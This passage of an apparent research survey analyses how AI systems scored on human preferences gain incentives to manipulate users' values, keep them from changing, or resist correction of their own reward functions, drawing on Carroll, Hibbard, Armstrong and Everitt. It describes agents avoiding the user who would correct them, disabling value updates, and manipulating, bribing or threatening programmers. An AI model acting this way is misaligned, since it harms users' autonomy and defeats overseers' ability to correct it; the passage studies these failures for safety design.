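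| Situation | Scored by Charlie's starting target | Scored by Charlie's target at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone, drinks one unit | −1 | −1 |
| Frightened, drinks two units | 0 | −5 |

Charlie has got what he originally wanted, but he is anxious and still falls short of his new standard. Over ten days at these levels, frightening him scores 0 under initial reward and −50 under live evaluation, while leaving him alone scores −10 under both. Even if his daily score under live evaluation were −5,000 instead of −5, frightening him would still score higher under initial reward. An AI using initial reward would therefore keep the same plan no matter how miserable it later made the person.

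Hibbard's design might do better with Charlie. The initial model human looks at the future before rating it, so she might notice that he is anxious and rate that future lower. The design would do less for Derek, who wants to be a poet even if it makes him unhappy.

### When preventing a change pays

In the poet example, the AI changes a person by serving his original preference. An AI can also gain by preventing a change that would otherwise have happened. Carroll and colleagues describe how this could happen in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game that researchers use as a test environment. A human player and a robot put onions into pots and carry finished soups on plates. The human at first enjoys only the plate task, but comes to enjoy any task more by doing it.

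Suppose the human wanders across the kitchen and is about to drop an onion into a pot on the way back. This would help the team, but it would also change the human from caring only about plates to caring equally about plates and onions, and the human would then spend more time on onions. A robot scored by the human's initial preference loses points when that happens, so it blocks the way to the pot. This is a thought experiment, not a test of a trained robot, but every step follows from the scoring rule.

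The ten-day assistant faces the same situation if its user's preferences can change on their own. Suppose she decides what the assistant delivers, and from day three she would want a different service, which her starting preferences rate at 3 a day. If the assistant allows the change, it scores 5 on each of the first two days and 3 on each of the remaining eight, for a total of 34. If it prevents the change, it scores 5 every day, for a total of 50.

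Preventing the change is therefore worth up to 16 points. The assistant could spend three days on it, losing 15 points, and still finish with 35. It might hide articles about the other service or keep her away from friends who use it.

This incentive is indirect, and it exists only because she acts on her new taste. If the assistant decided what to deliver, it could keep supplying the original service and score 50 whether or not she changed. It would have no reason to interfere with her taste, but she would spend eight days receiving something she no longer wanted.

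Her starting values could also remove the incentive. Suppose she initially cares about being free to change her mind, and so rates the later days at 5 when she has chosen the service herself. The AI then gains nothing by preventing the change. The DR-MDP has trouble representing this wish because its reward functions score changes in the world, not in the person's mind. Carroll and colleagues list this as a limitation. Hibbard's model human could express the wish if the simulation showed her enough to notice that someone had prevented her from changing. But not everyone would have this wish. A devout person may dread losing her faith more than almost anything else, and would want the AI to prevent it.

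Lock-in matters more the faster people's preferences change. *HorizonBench* (2026) includes a 13-week study in which 160 people rated six preferences related to a planned life event, once before the event and again two weeks later. After 17.5 percent of the events, between two and five of the six preferences had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. An assistant that kept using the ratings from before one of these events would get several preferences badly wrong within weeks.

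Lock-in can also happen without any incentive. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model a society in which everyone has a personal assistant. Experience pulls a person's values V toward the values E that suit present conditions. Relying on the assistant pulls them toward M, the assistant's record of the person's past values. Leaving out social influence and random exploration, the change in V at each step is:

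w · (E − V) + α · (M − V)

In the model, w is the strength of learning from experience and α is the strength of the assistant's pull. The full model lets the assistant update M. If M stays at 0 while conditions change to E = 1, V settles at w / (w + α). If the two are equally strong, the person gets halfway to the values that suit her new circumstances. If the assistant's pull is three times as strong as learning from experience, she gets a quarter of the way.

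Tomašev and colleagues measure her direct utility as exp(−β(V − E)²), which is 1 when her values fit her circumstances perfectly. With β = 1, it falls to 0.78 in the halfway case and 0.57 in the other. But the model defines utility as fit with present conditions, so any loyalty to older values counts as a loss. They note that resisting social change is sometimes a moral necessity.

### Two definitions of an incentive

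Everitt's causal-diagram work treats a fixed reference point as a way to remove an incentive, while Carroll and colleagues say it can create one. The two groups define "incentive" differently.

*Agent Incentives* defines an *instrumental control incentive* using a hypothetical swap. For a system that recommends posts, the swap keeps the post it actually shows but gives the user the opinion she would have had after seeing some other post. If the swap changes the system's expected score, the system can affect its score through her opinion.

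Carroll and colleagues' incentive for influence depends only on what happens to the person, compared with inaction. In their notation, the condition is

P(θ_0, …, θ_H−1 | π*) ≠ P(θ_0, …, θ_H−1 | π_noop)

for every optimal policy π*. Here π_noop is the inaction policy, and each side gives the probabilities of the ways the person's cognitive state could develop. Because side effects count, even an AI rewarded purely for acting at random would have an incentive for influence, if its random actions happened to change people.

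With scores fixed by the person's starting values, the definitions give these answers:

| Case | Instrumental control incentive? | Incentive for influence? |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant could persuade its user to like the cheap product | No | No |
| Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist and the AI's content keeps him one | No | Yes |
| The user would change her taste and choose another service | Yes | Yes |

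In the first case, the assistant scores best with ordinary service, and I assume that this does not affect her taste.

Bob's case is the one where the definitions give different results. The AI's score depends on what it shows him and on his starting taste. Changing his later beliefs wouldn't change that score, so the AI has no instrumental control incentive. But without the AI, Bob would return to his natural state, and the optimal policy prevents this.

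Conversely, a system can have an instrumental control incentive but no incentive for influence. Suppose a user would keep her present taste if left alone, but certain posts would shift it in a way that lowers the system's score. The system avoids those posts partly to protect her taste, so it has an instrumental control incentive. If its policy leaves her taste exactly as it would have been had the system done nothing, it has no incentive for influence.

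Carroll and colleagues' definition is usually more useful for deciding whether to deploy the system, since Bob is no better off if he is trapped by accident. However, a system has an incentive for influence under this definition only if every optimal policy influences the person. A system that can do equally well by manipulating her or leaving her alone therefore has no such incentive, but it might manipulate her anyway. The definition also doesn't distinguish good influence from bad, so a mathematics tutor that succeeds in teaching has an incentive for influence too.

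### Which self should decide

Fixing the reference point at the start gives a person's earlier self authority over all the later ones. Sometimes that is what the person asked for. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, then later asks it to order fast food. An assistant that always obeyed her latest request would be useless for her original purpose. The economist Thomas Schelling studied people who, like Alice, expect their resolve to fail and so make rules for themselves that they rely on others to enforce.

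A stronger argument for relying on the earlier self's preferences is that the AI can't have shaped them. The earlier Bob may be ignorant or prejudiced, but this AI didn't make him so. If he is satisfied after a year of conspiracy content, his satisfaction is weak evidence that the AI treated him well, because the AI produced it.

Later judgements aren't always wiser. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) discusses two groups of people who based their moral decisions on fewer features of the scenarios in later sessions than in earlier ones. If they had worked out what mattered to them, an AI should follow their later decisions, but if they had stopped considering all the information, their earlier decisions are the better guide.

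The first objection to favoring the earlier self is that the starting date is arbitrary. A person's values aren't especially sound just because she held them on the day someone switched on an AI. Parfit discusses a "present-aim theory", on which a person acts rationally by following her present aims, without giving special weight to future ones. Carroll and colleagues think initial reward roughly corresponds to this theory. But the theory is more convincing for a person deciding today than for an AI that has been running for thirty years, because the aims the AI serves are no longer anyone's present aims.

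An assistant that keeps acting on a user's earlier preferences can also override her when she is capable of deciding for herself. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) uses the term "relational schema lock-in" for cases where an assistant's accumulated picture of a user overrides her current instruction without her permission. The assistant that refuses Alice fast food has permission, at least from the earlier Alice, but most users never give such permission.

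The earlier self may also be unable to judge what she is missing. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some experiences, such as having a child, change people in ways they can't appreciate beforehand. Tomašev and colleagues draw on Paul's work to argue against freezing preferences, because anchoring people to their current values may keep them from having such experiences.

One alternative is to let the person who lives each life judge it. Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for changing selves*, considers someone who will prefer being unmarried if he marries and being married if he doesn't. Bykvist argues that a person's feelings about a life he never leads have no bearing on what he should do for his own good. Suppose the married man would rate marriage at 4 and single life at 7, while the single man would rate single life at 5 and marriage at 8. The 7 and the 8 are ratings of lives the rater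 never leads, so they don't count. That leaves 4 for marriage and 5 for single life, so he should stay single.

This is sensible advice for a man deciding about his own marriage, but it is risky as a rule for an AI because it assumes we can trust the later self's judgement. In the ten-day example, the user rates her life at 81 if she is persuaded and at 50 if she is not, so an AI following the rule would persuade her.

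Another alternative is to give every self some say. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew asks whether people should decide by their current, past or future values, or some mixture. He wrote the book after trying for a long time to decide whether to adopt a child, as he explains in *Choosing for Changing Selves I*. He proposes treating a person as a collective of selves with different values, and choosing by a weighted average of what those selves want.

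Averaging the scores of the user's starting and persuaded selves weakens the incentive to manipulate but may not remove it. The user of the ten-day assistant scores ordinary service at 50 and persuasion at 18 by her starting taste. Suppose her persuaded self would score them at 20 and 81. If the persuaded self gets a weight of w, ordinary service averages 50 − 30w and persuasion averages 18 + 63w, so persuasion wins once w is above about 0.34. To prevent this, the designer must give the persuaded self less weight, and the obvious reason for doing so is that the AI created that self. The designer therefore needs a view on which changes are legitimate before setting the weights.

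Carroll and colleagues raise two further difficulties. If someone resets the weights at each decision, a series of reasonable choices can add up to an inconsistent plan. And a person's present values may already include how much she cares about her future selves, in which case a separate weight would count that concern twice.

Pettigrew also suggested that people should approve both before and after of any "nudge", an attempt by a government or other institution to steer their choices. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein had suggested that a nudge is legitimate if people judge afterwards that it left them better off, but Pettigrew pointed out that a nudge could pass that test by changing people's preferences. Carroll and colleagues extend Pettigrew's idea to whole AI policies in an objective they call ParetoUD.

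Requiring approval from both selves would rule out what the AI does to Bob and protect the ten-day user from persuasion. But it would also rule out a personal trainer's nudge to a client who is too tired to want it, even though she would be glad of it an hour later.

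## Updating the reference point as people change

Hibbard expects people's values to change as they become richer, more intelligent and better educated. He asks whether anyone would want today's world run according to the prejudices of past centuries, and thinks it would be a catastrophe for AI systems to keep serving our old values. His acting agent therefore relearns its model periodically, perhaps at every time step, and takes people's values from the updated record. He also suggests updating the list of people whose values count, with those on the old list deciding by consensus who belongs on the new one.

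An agent that can foresee an update may try to influence it. Suppose the ten-day assistant chooses what to deliver, and its designers update the values it serves once, after day five. By then the user will have come, on her own, to prefer a different service. Her starting taste rates that service at 3 a day and the original at 5. Planning on day one by her starting taste, the assistant expects 25 from the first five days and 15 from the last five, a total of 40. It could get 50 by disabling the update or by keeping her taste as it was. With a fixed reference point, this assistant would have no reason to interfere with her taste. The update gives it one, because after day five it will deliver whatever she then prefers.

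The designers could instead have the assistant score each day by the values in force on that day. The assistant then gains by influencing the update. It gives ordinary service for four days and earns 20, spends the fifth day persuading her to like the cheap product and earns nothing, and then earns 9 a day for five days. The total is 65, compared with 50 if it gives her what she wants for all ten days.

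Hibbard calls the first problem an inconsistency between the agent's utility function and its definition. The definition includes the update, but the utility function gives the agent a reason to remove it. Similarly, an agent that maximises utility under a constraint has a reason to remove the constraint. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) uses the term "motivated value selection" for an agent that lets its current values influence which values it will acquire.

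### Cake or death

Armstrong's main example is an agent that doesn't know whether it should bake cakes or kill people, and gives each answer a probability of one half. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths. Before acting, it can ask its programmers which is right, and it will fully accept their answer.

Suppose the agent judges every outcome by its present, divided values. If it asks and hears "cake", it will bake one cake, which it now values at 0.5. If it hears "death", it will cause three deaths, which it now values at 1.5. Asking is therefore worth 1 on average. Without asking, it will cause three deaths, worth 1.5, so it chooses not to ask.

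This agent goes wrong because it uses its current values to judge what it will do later with better ones. Armstrong fixes this by judging each outcome by the values that would be correct in that outcome. A cake baked after hearing "cake" is then worth 1, and three deaths after hearing "death" are worth 3. Asking is worth 2 on average, so the agent asks.

The repaired agent still fails if it can predict the answer. If it has worked out that the programmers will say "cake", asking is now worth 1, while staying ignorant is still worth 1.5. If it could bake three cakes or cause one death, the same answer would be worth 3, and it would give up as much as 1.5 to hear it. Such an agent could choose whom to ask, wait until they were tired, or ask them leading questions. In extreme cases it could bribe or threaten them.

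Armstrong looks for a cure in the way a rational agent treats evidence. Someone who expects to be convinced of something tomorrow should be convinced already, so the average of her possible future probabilities has to equal her present one. He asks for the same with values. For every utility function u and every action a:

expected P(u is correct) after a = P(u is correct) now

An agent that knows its programmers will say "cake" must then value cake already, and gains nothing by avoiding the question.

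Armstrong also shows that this equation is too weak. Suppose the agent can make either three cakes or one death, or else one cake or three deaths, and will learn which before it acts. It expects the programmers to tell it that whichever is harder to make is the moral option. Cake and death each keep a probability of one half, so the equation holds. But once the agent is told, it will make one of the harder option, worth 1. If it weren't told, it would make three of the easier option, with an expected value of 1.5, so it does better by not being told. The equation therefore has to hold given any fact, such as that cakes are easier to make. Armstrong doesn't know how to build an agent that meets this stronger requirement, and suspects it may be too strong to be useful.

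The requirement also works better when the agent is learning the user's values than when those values are changing, because it assumes that one utility function is correct all along and that the agent is finding out which. If a user will want a different service starting on day three, an assistant that predicts this on day one and adopts her future values immediately would start providing that service before she wants it.

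### Planning with the present reward function

Another approach lets the reward function change but keeps the change out of the agent's calculations. Everitt and colleagues call it *current-reward-function optimisation*, and trace it to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2007 work on programs that can rewrite any part of themselves. At every step the agent scores all the futures it can imagine with the reward function it has at that step. If Θ_t stands for the function installed at time t, and R(S_t; Θ) for the reward that a function Θ gives to the state of the world S_t, the two objectives at step k are:

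ordinary agent: Σ R(S_t; Θ_t)

current-reward-function agent: Σ R(S_t; Θ_k)

Both sums cover future steps, starting at t = k + 1. An ordinary agent can raise its total by installing a function tomorrow that assigns higher values. The other agent can't, because tomorrow's function doesn't appear in today's total. Tomorrow, k increases by one and this agent plans again with whatever function it then has.

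The agent may therefore undo its own work, because its current objective differs from the one it will pursue later. This conflict is called *time inconsistency*, and Everitt and colleagues distinguish two ways of handling it. A *TI-considering* agent plans around the prediction that its later self will follow the later objective. A *TI-ignoring* agent plans as if its current objective will determine all its future actions, even though it won't.

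Their example is a small grid world in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds. The reward at each step is:

Θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area)

The starting function mistakenly rewards rocks instead of diamonds. If the agent passes the tile where the user stands, the user corrects this to +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. Two other tiles each represent one of these parameters, and stepping on one flips its parameter between −1 and +1.

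| Agent | What it does about the reward function | What it collects |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Sets both parameters to +1 | Rocks and diamonds |
| TI-considering | Avoids the user and the parameter tiles | Rocks |
| TI-ignoring | Neither avoids the user nor changes the parameters | Diamonds |

Suppose there are two rocks and one diamond, and the starting function gives +1 for a rock and −1 for a diamond. The ordinary agent makes everything valuable and gets 3 per step. The TI-considering agent expects 2 per step from the rocks. It walks around the user because it predicts that if it passes them, its later self will remove the rocks and bring in the diamond, which its present function scores at −1.

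The TI-ignoring agent plans as if it will keep collecting rocks, so it expects 2 per step from them whether or not it meets the user. It has no reason to take a detour, so it passes the user, who corrects its function, and it then collects the diamond. This good result depends partly on the grid's layout. If the user stood in a far corner, the agent would have no reason to go there and would collect rocks indefinitely.

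Causal influence diagrams show where the three agents differ. For the ordinary agent, a path runs from its action to the next reward function and then directly to its reward. For the TI-considering agent, the path from the next reward function to the reward goes through the agent's later action and then the state of the world. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the only thing this agent can want to do with its reward function is preserve it. The TI-ignoring agent's diagram has no path from later reward functions to the reward, so the agent has no instrumental goal of protecting or changing them.

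A TI-considering agent guards its function against accidents, while a TI-ignoring agent lets the user correct it, so which is better depends on the danger. Designers may produce either kind unintentionally. Q-learning, a common training method, values an action by assuming that the best-scoring action will follow, and Everitt and colleagues suggest that it may produce TI-ignoring agents. SARSA, a related method, uses the action that the agent actually takes next, and some variants may produce TI-considering agents.

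### When the reward function is a person's taste

These conclusions depend on assumptions that Everitt and colleagues state. Both kinds of agent need a reward function that is *private*, meaning it affects the world only through what the agent does. If other people can read the function, the agent may want to change it, for example to convince them that it will cooperate. The function must also score states of the world rather than later reward functions. For TI-considering agents, it must also carry no information about how the world will develop.

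The TI-ignoring design removes the assistant's incentive to protect its stored copy of the user's values, but an indirect incentive to protect the values themselves remains. The copy could be private, but her values are not, because she acts on them. In the earlier example where she decides what the assistant delivers and her taste changes on day three, a TI-ignoring assistant still gains up to 16 points by preventing the change. Updating its copy every day doesn't help, since each day's plan uses that day's copy.

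The design also makes the agent ignore preference changes it can predict. A TI-ignoring assistant that knows its user will become vegetarian next month may still fill her freezer with a year's supply of discounted meat.

Armstrong reaches much the same behaviour by a different route, which he calls value-change indifference. When the agent moves from utility function u to utility function v, its utility becomes:

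v − E(v | the update happens) + E(u | the update fails)

(This omits a constant left over from earlier updates.) The first correction subtracts the utility the agent expects, as measured by its new values, and the second adds the utility it would have expected, as measured by its old ones. Armstrong makes the second term well defined by sending the update signal through a random device that has a tiny chance of blocking it permanently.

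In the example with an update after day five, ordinary service would have earned the assistant 50 by the old taste if the update had failed, so it expects 50 whatever the new taste is. If it spends day five on persuasion, the second correction falls to 45, and the first cancels the 9 a day it would otherwise earn from her new taste. Persuasion therefore lowers its expected total by 5, and disabling the update would gain it nothing.

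Armstrong proves that the agent maximises utility function u before the change and v after it, and gains nothing by blocking the change or causing it. But he acknowledges that such an agent would sacrifice anything it may value later for a tiny gain now, and says indifference requires this. The agent also has no motive to keep the update mechanism working, and it might build helper agents that lack the mechanism.

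### Withholding credit when people become easier to please

Hibbard's later design, the *self-modelling agent*, is meant to take updates into account without rewarding the agent for changing people. He also developed it partly because an agent with limited computing power can't work out in advance what it would do with more. The agent therefore learns from its past actions instead of searching through possible futures. It calculates how well things went after each action, learns to predict that value, and takes the action with the highest prediction. Hibbard compares it to the DeepMind program that learned to play Atari games from their scores.

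The calculation uses his three-argument utility function U, whose middle argument supplies the values. For an action taken at step i, define:

V_i(n) = weighted average of U(h_i−1, h_n, h_j), for every j from i to the present

The histories h_j cover everything from the action up to now, and n determines which people judge them. The agent normally credits the action with V_i(i−1), the value of what followed according to people as they were just before the action.

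Each action in the record has its own reference point, so the scores the agent learns from already reflect the updates. The agent learns to predict the results of a procedure that keeps updating its values, so the updates don't conflict with what it is maximising. Hibbard claims only that this design makes the agent less likely to interfere with its own utility definition, and has no proof that it won't.

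He thinks that fresh values would still give the agent an incentive to modify people, so he adds a filter. It compares how people rate the same events before and after the action:

δ(n) = V_i(n) − V_i(i−1)

The events, the weights and the model of the world are the same in both terms. If δ(n) is positive, people at time n are easier to please than people were just before the action. The designer then picks one of three conditions, each covering every n from i to the present:

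1. Every δ(n) is zero or less.
2. The sum of all the δ(n) is zero or less.
3. The sum of (n − i + 1) · δ(n) is zero or less.

If an action fails the chosen condition, the agent gives that action a value of 0, the lowest possible rating. The third condition gives later differences more weight. Hibbard describes it as a test of the slope of a straight line fitted to the differences, which is correct if the line must start at zero just before the action.

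The conditions can disagree, as three short series of differences show:

| Differences at three successive times | Condition 1 | Condition 2 | Condition 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1, 0, +0.1 | Fails | Passes (sum 0) | Fails (weighted sum +0.2) |
| +0.1, 0, −0.1 | Fails | Passes (sum 0) | Passes (weighted sum −0.2) |
| +0.3, 0, −0.1 | Fails | Fails (sum +0.2) | Passes (weighted sum 0) |

In the top row, the action makes people slightly harder to please at first and easier to please later. The second condition allows the early loss to offset the later gain. The third doesn't, but it allows the action in the bottom row, which makes people much easier to please for a while. Only the first condition rules out every increase in how easy people are to please.

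The filter improves on Hibbard's 2012 design when people don't object beforehand to being changed. In the earlier traffic example, people initially gave safer roads and a population afraid to travel the same rating, 0.7, so the agent was indifferent between them. If the frightened people later rate their quiet streets at 0.9, their rating is 0.2 higher than the original one, so the plan to frighten them scores 0 and the agent redesigns the roads instead.

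It works less well when the effects are slow. In the top row, if the agent evaluates the action after only one or two of the three times have passed, all the differences so far are zero or negative. The action therefore passes every condition, and the agent learns to repeat it. A campaign that takes ten years to make people more compliant could pass every condition for most of the decade. The design also relies on past cases. If the agent thinks of a kind of manipulation it has never tried, there is no zero on record to deter it, and it has to generalise from other kinds.

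### Education, and changes that would have happened anyway

Suppose the AI offers a music course, and the people who take it come to enjoy their town's concerts more. They rate the same evenings higher than before, so δ(n) is positive and the agent records the course as worthless. If a course in political history makes people angrier about how their town is run, δ(n) is negative and the course passes. The filter therefore blocks or permits education based on whether people end up more content, which has little to do with whether they learned anything. This fits poorly with Hibbard's aim of a design that keeps up with people as they become better educated.

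The filter also lets through manipulation that leaves people less satisfied. Derek, the man in the earlier example who wanted to be a poet and then hated it, rates a life of poetry highly beforehand and badly afterwards. His later rating minus his earlier one is negative, so the filter doesn't block the agent's encouragement. The agent scores that encouragement by Derek's high earlier rating, so it has an incentive to encourage the next person like him.

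A more basic problem is that the definition can blame the AI for changes it did not cause. Hibbard describes δ(n) as a measure of the increase in value "attributable to modification of human values by action" a_i, but the formula only compares people before and after the action, with no baseline for how they would have changed anyway. Suppose people grow more contented over a year for reasons unrelated to the AI, and by the end rate the same events 0.1 higher. Under the first condition, everything the AI did at the start of the year gets 0, and doing nothing also gets 0.

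A rule meant to stop the AI from making people easier to please could then reward it for keeping them discontented. If some action stopped people from mellowing, δ(n) would stay at zero and the action would keep its ordinary score, perhaps 0.4, while every alternative scored 0.

Hibbard also writes the rule as an ordinary utility function, which lets him apply a proof that an ideal agent won't choose to modify itself. In that version, the utility is 0 if any past action fails the condition. A single year of growing contentment could make every available future worth 0, and the agent would have no reason to prefer one action to another until the differences fell again.

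A designer could try to repair the filter by subtracting the change that would have occurred without the action. That requires estimating what people would have come to value in a situation that never happened.

### Choosing among values by changing people

An AI with no incentive to change people may still end up choosing their values. Suppose its goal is to serve whatever people value. What they value depends partly on upbringing, schooling, the media and one another, and a powerful AI will affect all of these whatever it does. Several different futures might each satisfy the goal completely, because the people in each one approve of what they get. The goal doesn't favour any of these futures, so the outcome will depend on something else, such as which one takes the fewest resources to reach, or chance.

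An AI whose goal is to satisfy human preferences can change what people want and then supply it, all without changing its own goal. A common argument in AI safety holds that an intelligent agent will protect its goal, since an agent with a different goal would do less to achieve the current one. That argument therefore does not rule out this kind of manipulation.

Making the agent indifferent to updates also doesn't help much. A TI-ignoring agent plans by people's current values and has no incentive to influence their future ones, but it can still change them by accident. If its news summaries happen to make readers a little more suspicious of strangers, the next update includes that suspicion, and the agent starts to serve it. With a permanently fixed reference point, the summaries could still make readers more suspicious, but this wouldn't change the values the agent serves.

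Small changes can add up to one that nobody would have accepted at the start. Suppose each yearly update preserves 95 percent of what people valued the year before, and everyone finds that acceptable. If the losses compound, about 36 percent of the original values remain after twenty years. Gene editing and brain implants could eventually change people much more than persuasion can, and some of those changes would pass to their children.

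A designer could limit the drift by penalising distance from the values people held before powerful AI existed. But for the penalty to last, later generations must be unable to remove it, even if they have good reasons to. If they can remove it, it will last only as long as they share enough of the original values to want it.

One reply is to hold constant only what people want for its own sake, and let them revise their views about how to get it. Learning that a medicine doesn't work should change what someone wants from a pharmacist, but not her wish to be healthy. But many people have never sorted their wants this way, and people sometimes choose to change quite basic ones, as when they pay for drugs that weaken their appetite.

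An AI that serves people's current values may well notice that it is causing those values to drift, but it has no reason to stop in order to preserve the values of earlier generations. If it did preserve them, it would be using a fixed reference point again. This is the problem with another reply, which holds that an AI clever enough to cause the drift would also be clever enough to notice it and stop.

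Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that AI will influence what people want and propose to regulate how it does so. They cite research in psychology and economics suggesting that people form many of their preferences as they choose and act, so there may be no untouched set of values for an AI to leave alone. They also criticise ParetoUD, the rule from Carroll and colleagues that requires approval from all of a person's selves. Doing nothing always passes that rule, and they expect that in practice the rule would often recommend only inaction.

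In Kanwal and Tran's model, the AI tries to improve a person's wellbeing over a whole course of events, subject to constraints on which policies it may use. One constraint, *inner coherence*, limits the total conflict between the person's short-term wants, practical goals, identity and deeper values. Another, *reflective endorsement*, limits how dissatisfied she may be when she looks back with the preferences she has at the end. Kanwal and Tran present this as a sketch, and someone would still have to decide how much conflict or dissatisfaction is too much.

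Reflective endorsement and Hibbard's filter have nearly opposite weaknesses:

| Change | Filter: later people must not be easier to please | Endorsement: the later person must approve |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant persuades its user to like the cheap product | Blocks | Allows |
| A music course teaches someone to enjoy concerts | Blocks | Allows |
| An assistant turns Derek into a poet who hates poetry | Allows | Blocks |

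An AI could pass the endorsement test even in Derek's case by restoring his love of poetry just before the final evaluation. Requiring both tests would stop the persuasion and protect Derek, but it would also block the music course.

Neither test distinguishes the persuasion from the course, because both measure only how satisfied people are before and after. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* sets a stricter standard: an AI should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. To meet it, a designer would have to examine how each change came about, including whether the user knew what the assistant was doing and could have refused.

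## Using the preferences people would have had without the AI

Scoring an AI by people's initial preferences gives it a reason to keep those preferences from changing, while scoring it by their updated preferences means that its own influence can shape what it is scored on. A designer can try to avoid both problems by scoring the AI at each point in time by the preferences people would have had by then if it had done nothing. A preference that a user has developed by day ten then counts only if she would have developed it anyway.

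### Scoring by natural change

Carroll and colleagues assume that one of the AI's possible actions amounts to doing nothing. The inaction policy takes that action at every step. The way a person's values would develop under it is her *natural reward evolution*, which is a set of probabilities because chance affects how people change. Their *natural-shifts* objective scores each step by the values she would have had at that step under inaction:

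U_NS = Σ_t Σ_θ P(θ_t = θ | π_noop) · R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_t+1)

As before, θ is a possible cognitive state, R_θ is the reward function that goes with it, and π_noop is the inaction policy. The inner sum averages the ratings of all the people she might have become without the AI, weighted by probability. The AI's actions affect what happens to her, but not the weights or the reward functions, so the AI can't gain by changing the preferences used to rate outcomes.

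The user from the earlier example decides what the ten-day assistant delivers and will want a different service from day three. Under her starting taste, she rates the new service at 3 a day and the old one at 5. Suppose that without the AI she would, from day three, rate the new service at 6 and the old one at 2, and would still rate the cheap product at 2.

| What the assistant does | Scored by her starting taste | Scored by her natural taste |
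|---|---|---|
| Allows the change | 34 | 58 |
| Prevents the change | 50 | 26 |
| Persuades her to like the cheap product | 18 | 18 |

Preventing the change now loses 32 points instead of gaining 16. Persuasion still scores badly, so the assistant does best by not influencing her taste.

The rule also helps Bob if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI starts. Without the AI, he would return to his natural state after one step, so his influenced self judges only the first step and his natural self judges the rest. Under the best plan, the AI shows him conspiracy content once and then stops, whereas under initial reward it kept showing him that content indefinitely.

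This works only if the designers measure natural change from the day the AI started. If they restart the forecast at every step from Bob's present state, Bob is always a conspiracy theorist at the first step of the AI's plan. The AI therefore shows him the content and plans to stop at the next step. At the next step he is still a conspiracy theorist, so the AI makes the same plan again.

### When the natural self is a poor judge

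The formula averages over the tastes a user might have, so the resulting values may not match anyone's actual preferences. Suppose the user had only a 60 percent chance of changing her taste by day three. The formula gives the new service a value of 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 3 = 4.8 and the old one a value of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 5 = 3.2. If the assistant decides what to deliver, it will deliver the new service even when her taste hasn't changed.

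This definition can also leave out suffering that a person would not have experienced without the AI. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a reader enjoys clickbait more than ordinary news, but it makes her lose faith in the site, and she then enjoys its recommendations less. Without the AI, she would have read ordinary news and kept trusting the site. The AI therefore scores every step by the preferences of a trusting reader, who likes clickbait, and keeps serving it however disappointed the real reader becomes. Similarly, Derek wants to be a poet but would hate the life. Without the AI, he would have kept his ambition, so the AI uses that ambition to score the outcome and pushes him into poetry.

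The objective also doesn't reward the AI for improving someone's values. If a user comes to love concerts through a music course the AI offered, the AI still rates concerts as she would have without the course. Like frozen ratings, the objective also ignores true information. If, without the AI, a user would never have learned that her usual brand contains lead, the AI scores best by continuing to buy that brand.

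### The recommender experiment

The natural-shifts idea grew out of work on recommender systems. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) aimed to predict, before deployment, how a recommender would change its users' preferences, and to train one that would change them less.

The method starts with a record of the lists that past recommenders showed each user and the items she picked. A neural network takes this record as input and outputs an estimate of her present preferences, in the form of probabilities. A fixed formula, the *choice model*, uses this estimate to predict what she will pick from the next list, and training corrects the network when the prediction is wrong. Nobody observes preferences directly, but the network needs good estimates of them to predict choices accurately.

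The trained network can then simulate users of a recommender that nobody has tried. The recommender offers a list, the network picks an item as a user might, and the list and the choice both go into the history the network uses for its next prediction. Averaging many runs gives a forecast of how users' preferences would change.

Carroll and colleagues would ideally define natural preferences using people who could see all the available content and choose freely among it. No data exist on such people, so they substitute a recommender that picks content at random. For each item a user picks, their training objective adds three scores, which measure how well the item matches her preferences at the time, her starting preferences, and the preferences she would have had by then under random recommendations. The last two scores act as a penalty because they fall when the recommender moves users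 toward items they would dislike under their starting or natural preferences.

The test used simulated users because the researchers could check the estimates against true preferences only in simulation. Each user's taste was represented as a direction on a circle, initially near 130 degrees. Users gradually adopted tastes that the content they expected to see would satisfy. Users with tastes near 80 or 270 degrees made more predictable choices, so the recommender could get more engagement from them, especially near 270. Under random recommendations, users drifted toward 80. A recommender trained to maximise long-term engagement moved them toward 270 instead.

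These are the average totals for recommenders that trained directly on the simulated users:

| Preferences used for scoring | Short-sighted, no penalty | Long-term, no penalty | Long-term, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Starting | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Natural | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 16.05 |

The long-term recommender without a penalty got the most engagement, but it did so by giving people things they would on balance have disliked if it had not influenced their preferences. With the penalty, it gave them things they would on balance have liked, and engagement fell by about 30 percent. The paper calls this loss slight, but a company that depends on engagement might consider it large.

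A real company couldn't train on its users' true preferences, so the researchers also trained recommenders entirely on the learned user model. Measured on the true preferences, the penalised recommender scored 15.52 in total and the unpenalised one 3.36. The user model estimated these totals at 15.15 and 7.17, which ranked the two correctly but greatly overestimated the unpenalised, manipulative one. It estimated that recommender's natural-preference score at 1.48 when the true figure was −1.83, so a designer who looked at that estimate alone would have thought the recommender mildly good for people.

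The experiment also favoured the method because half of the training records came from a recommender that showed an unbiased mix of content 80 percent of the time. The network was therefore trained on plenty of behaviour close to the baseline it had to predict. Few real platforms have such records. The objective also includes starting preferences, so the results don't show how well an objective based on natural preferences alone would work.

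Three of the four authors returned to the idea in the 2024 paper that presents the natural-shifts objective as one of eight and describes how it fails in the cases of Derek and the clickbait reader. They still left work with real human data for the future.

### Blocking the path through people's minds

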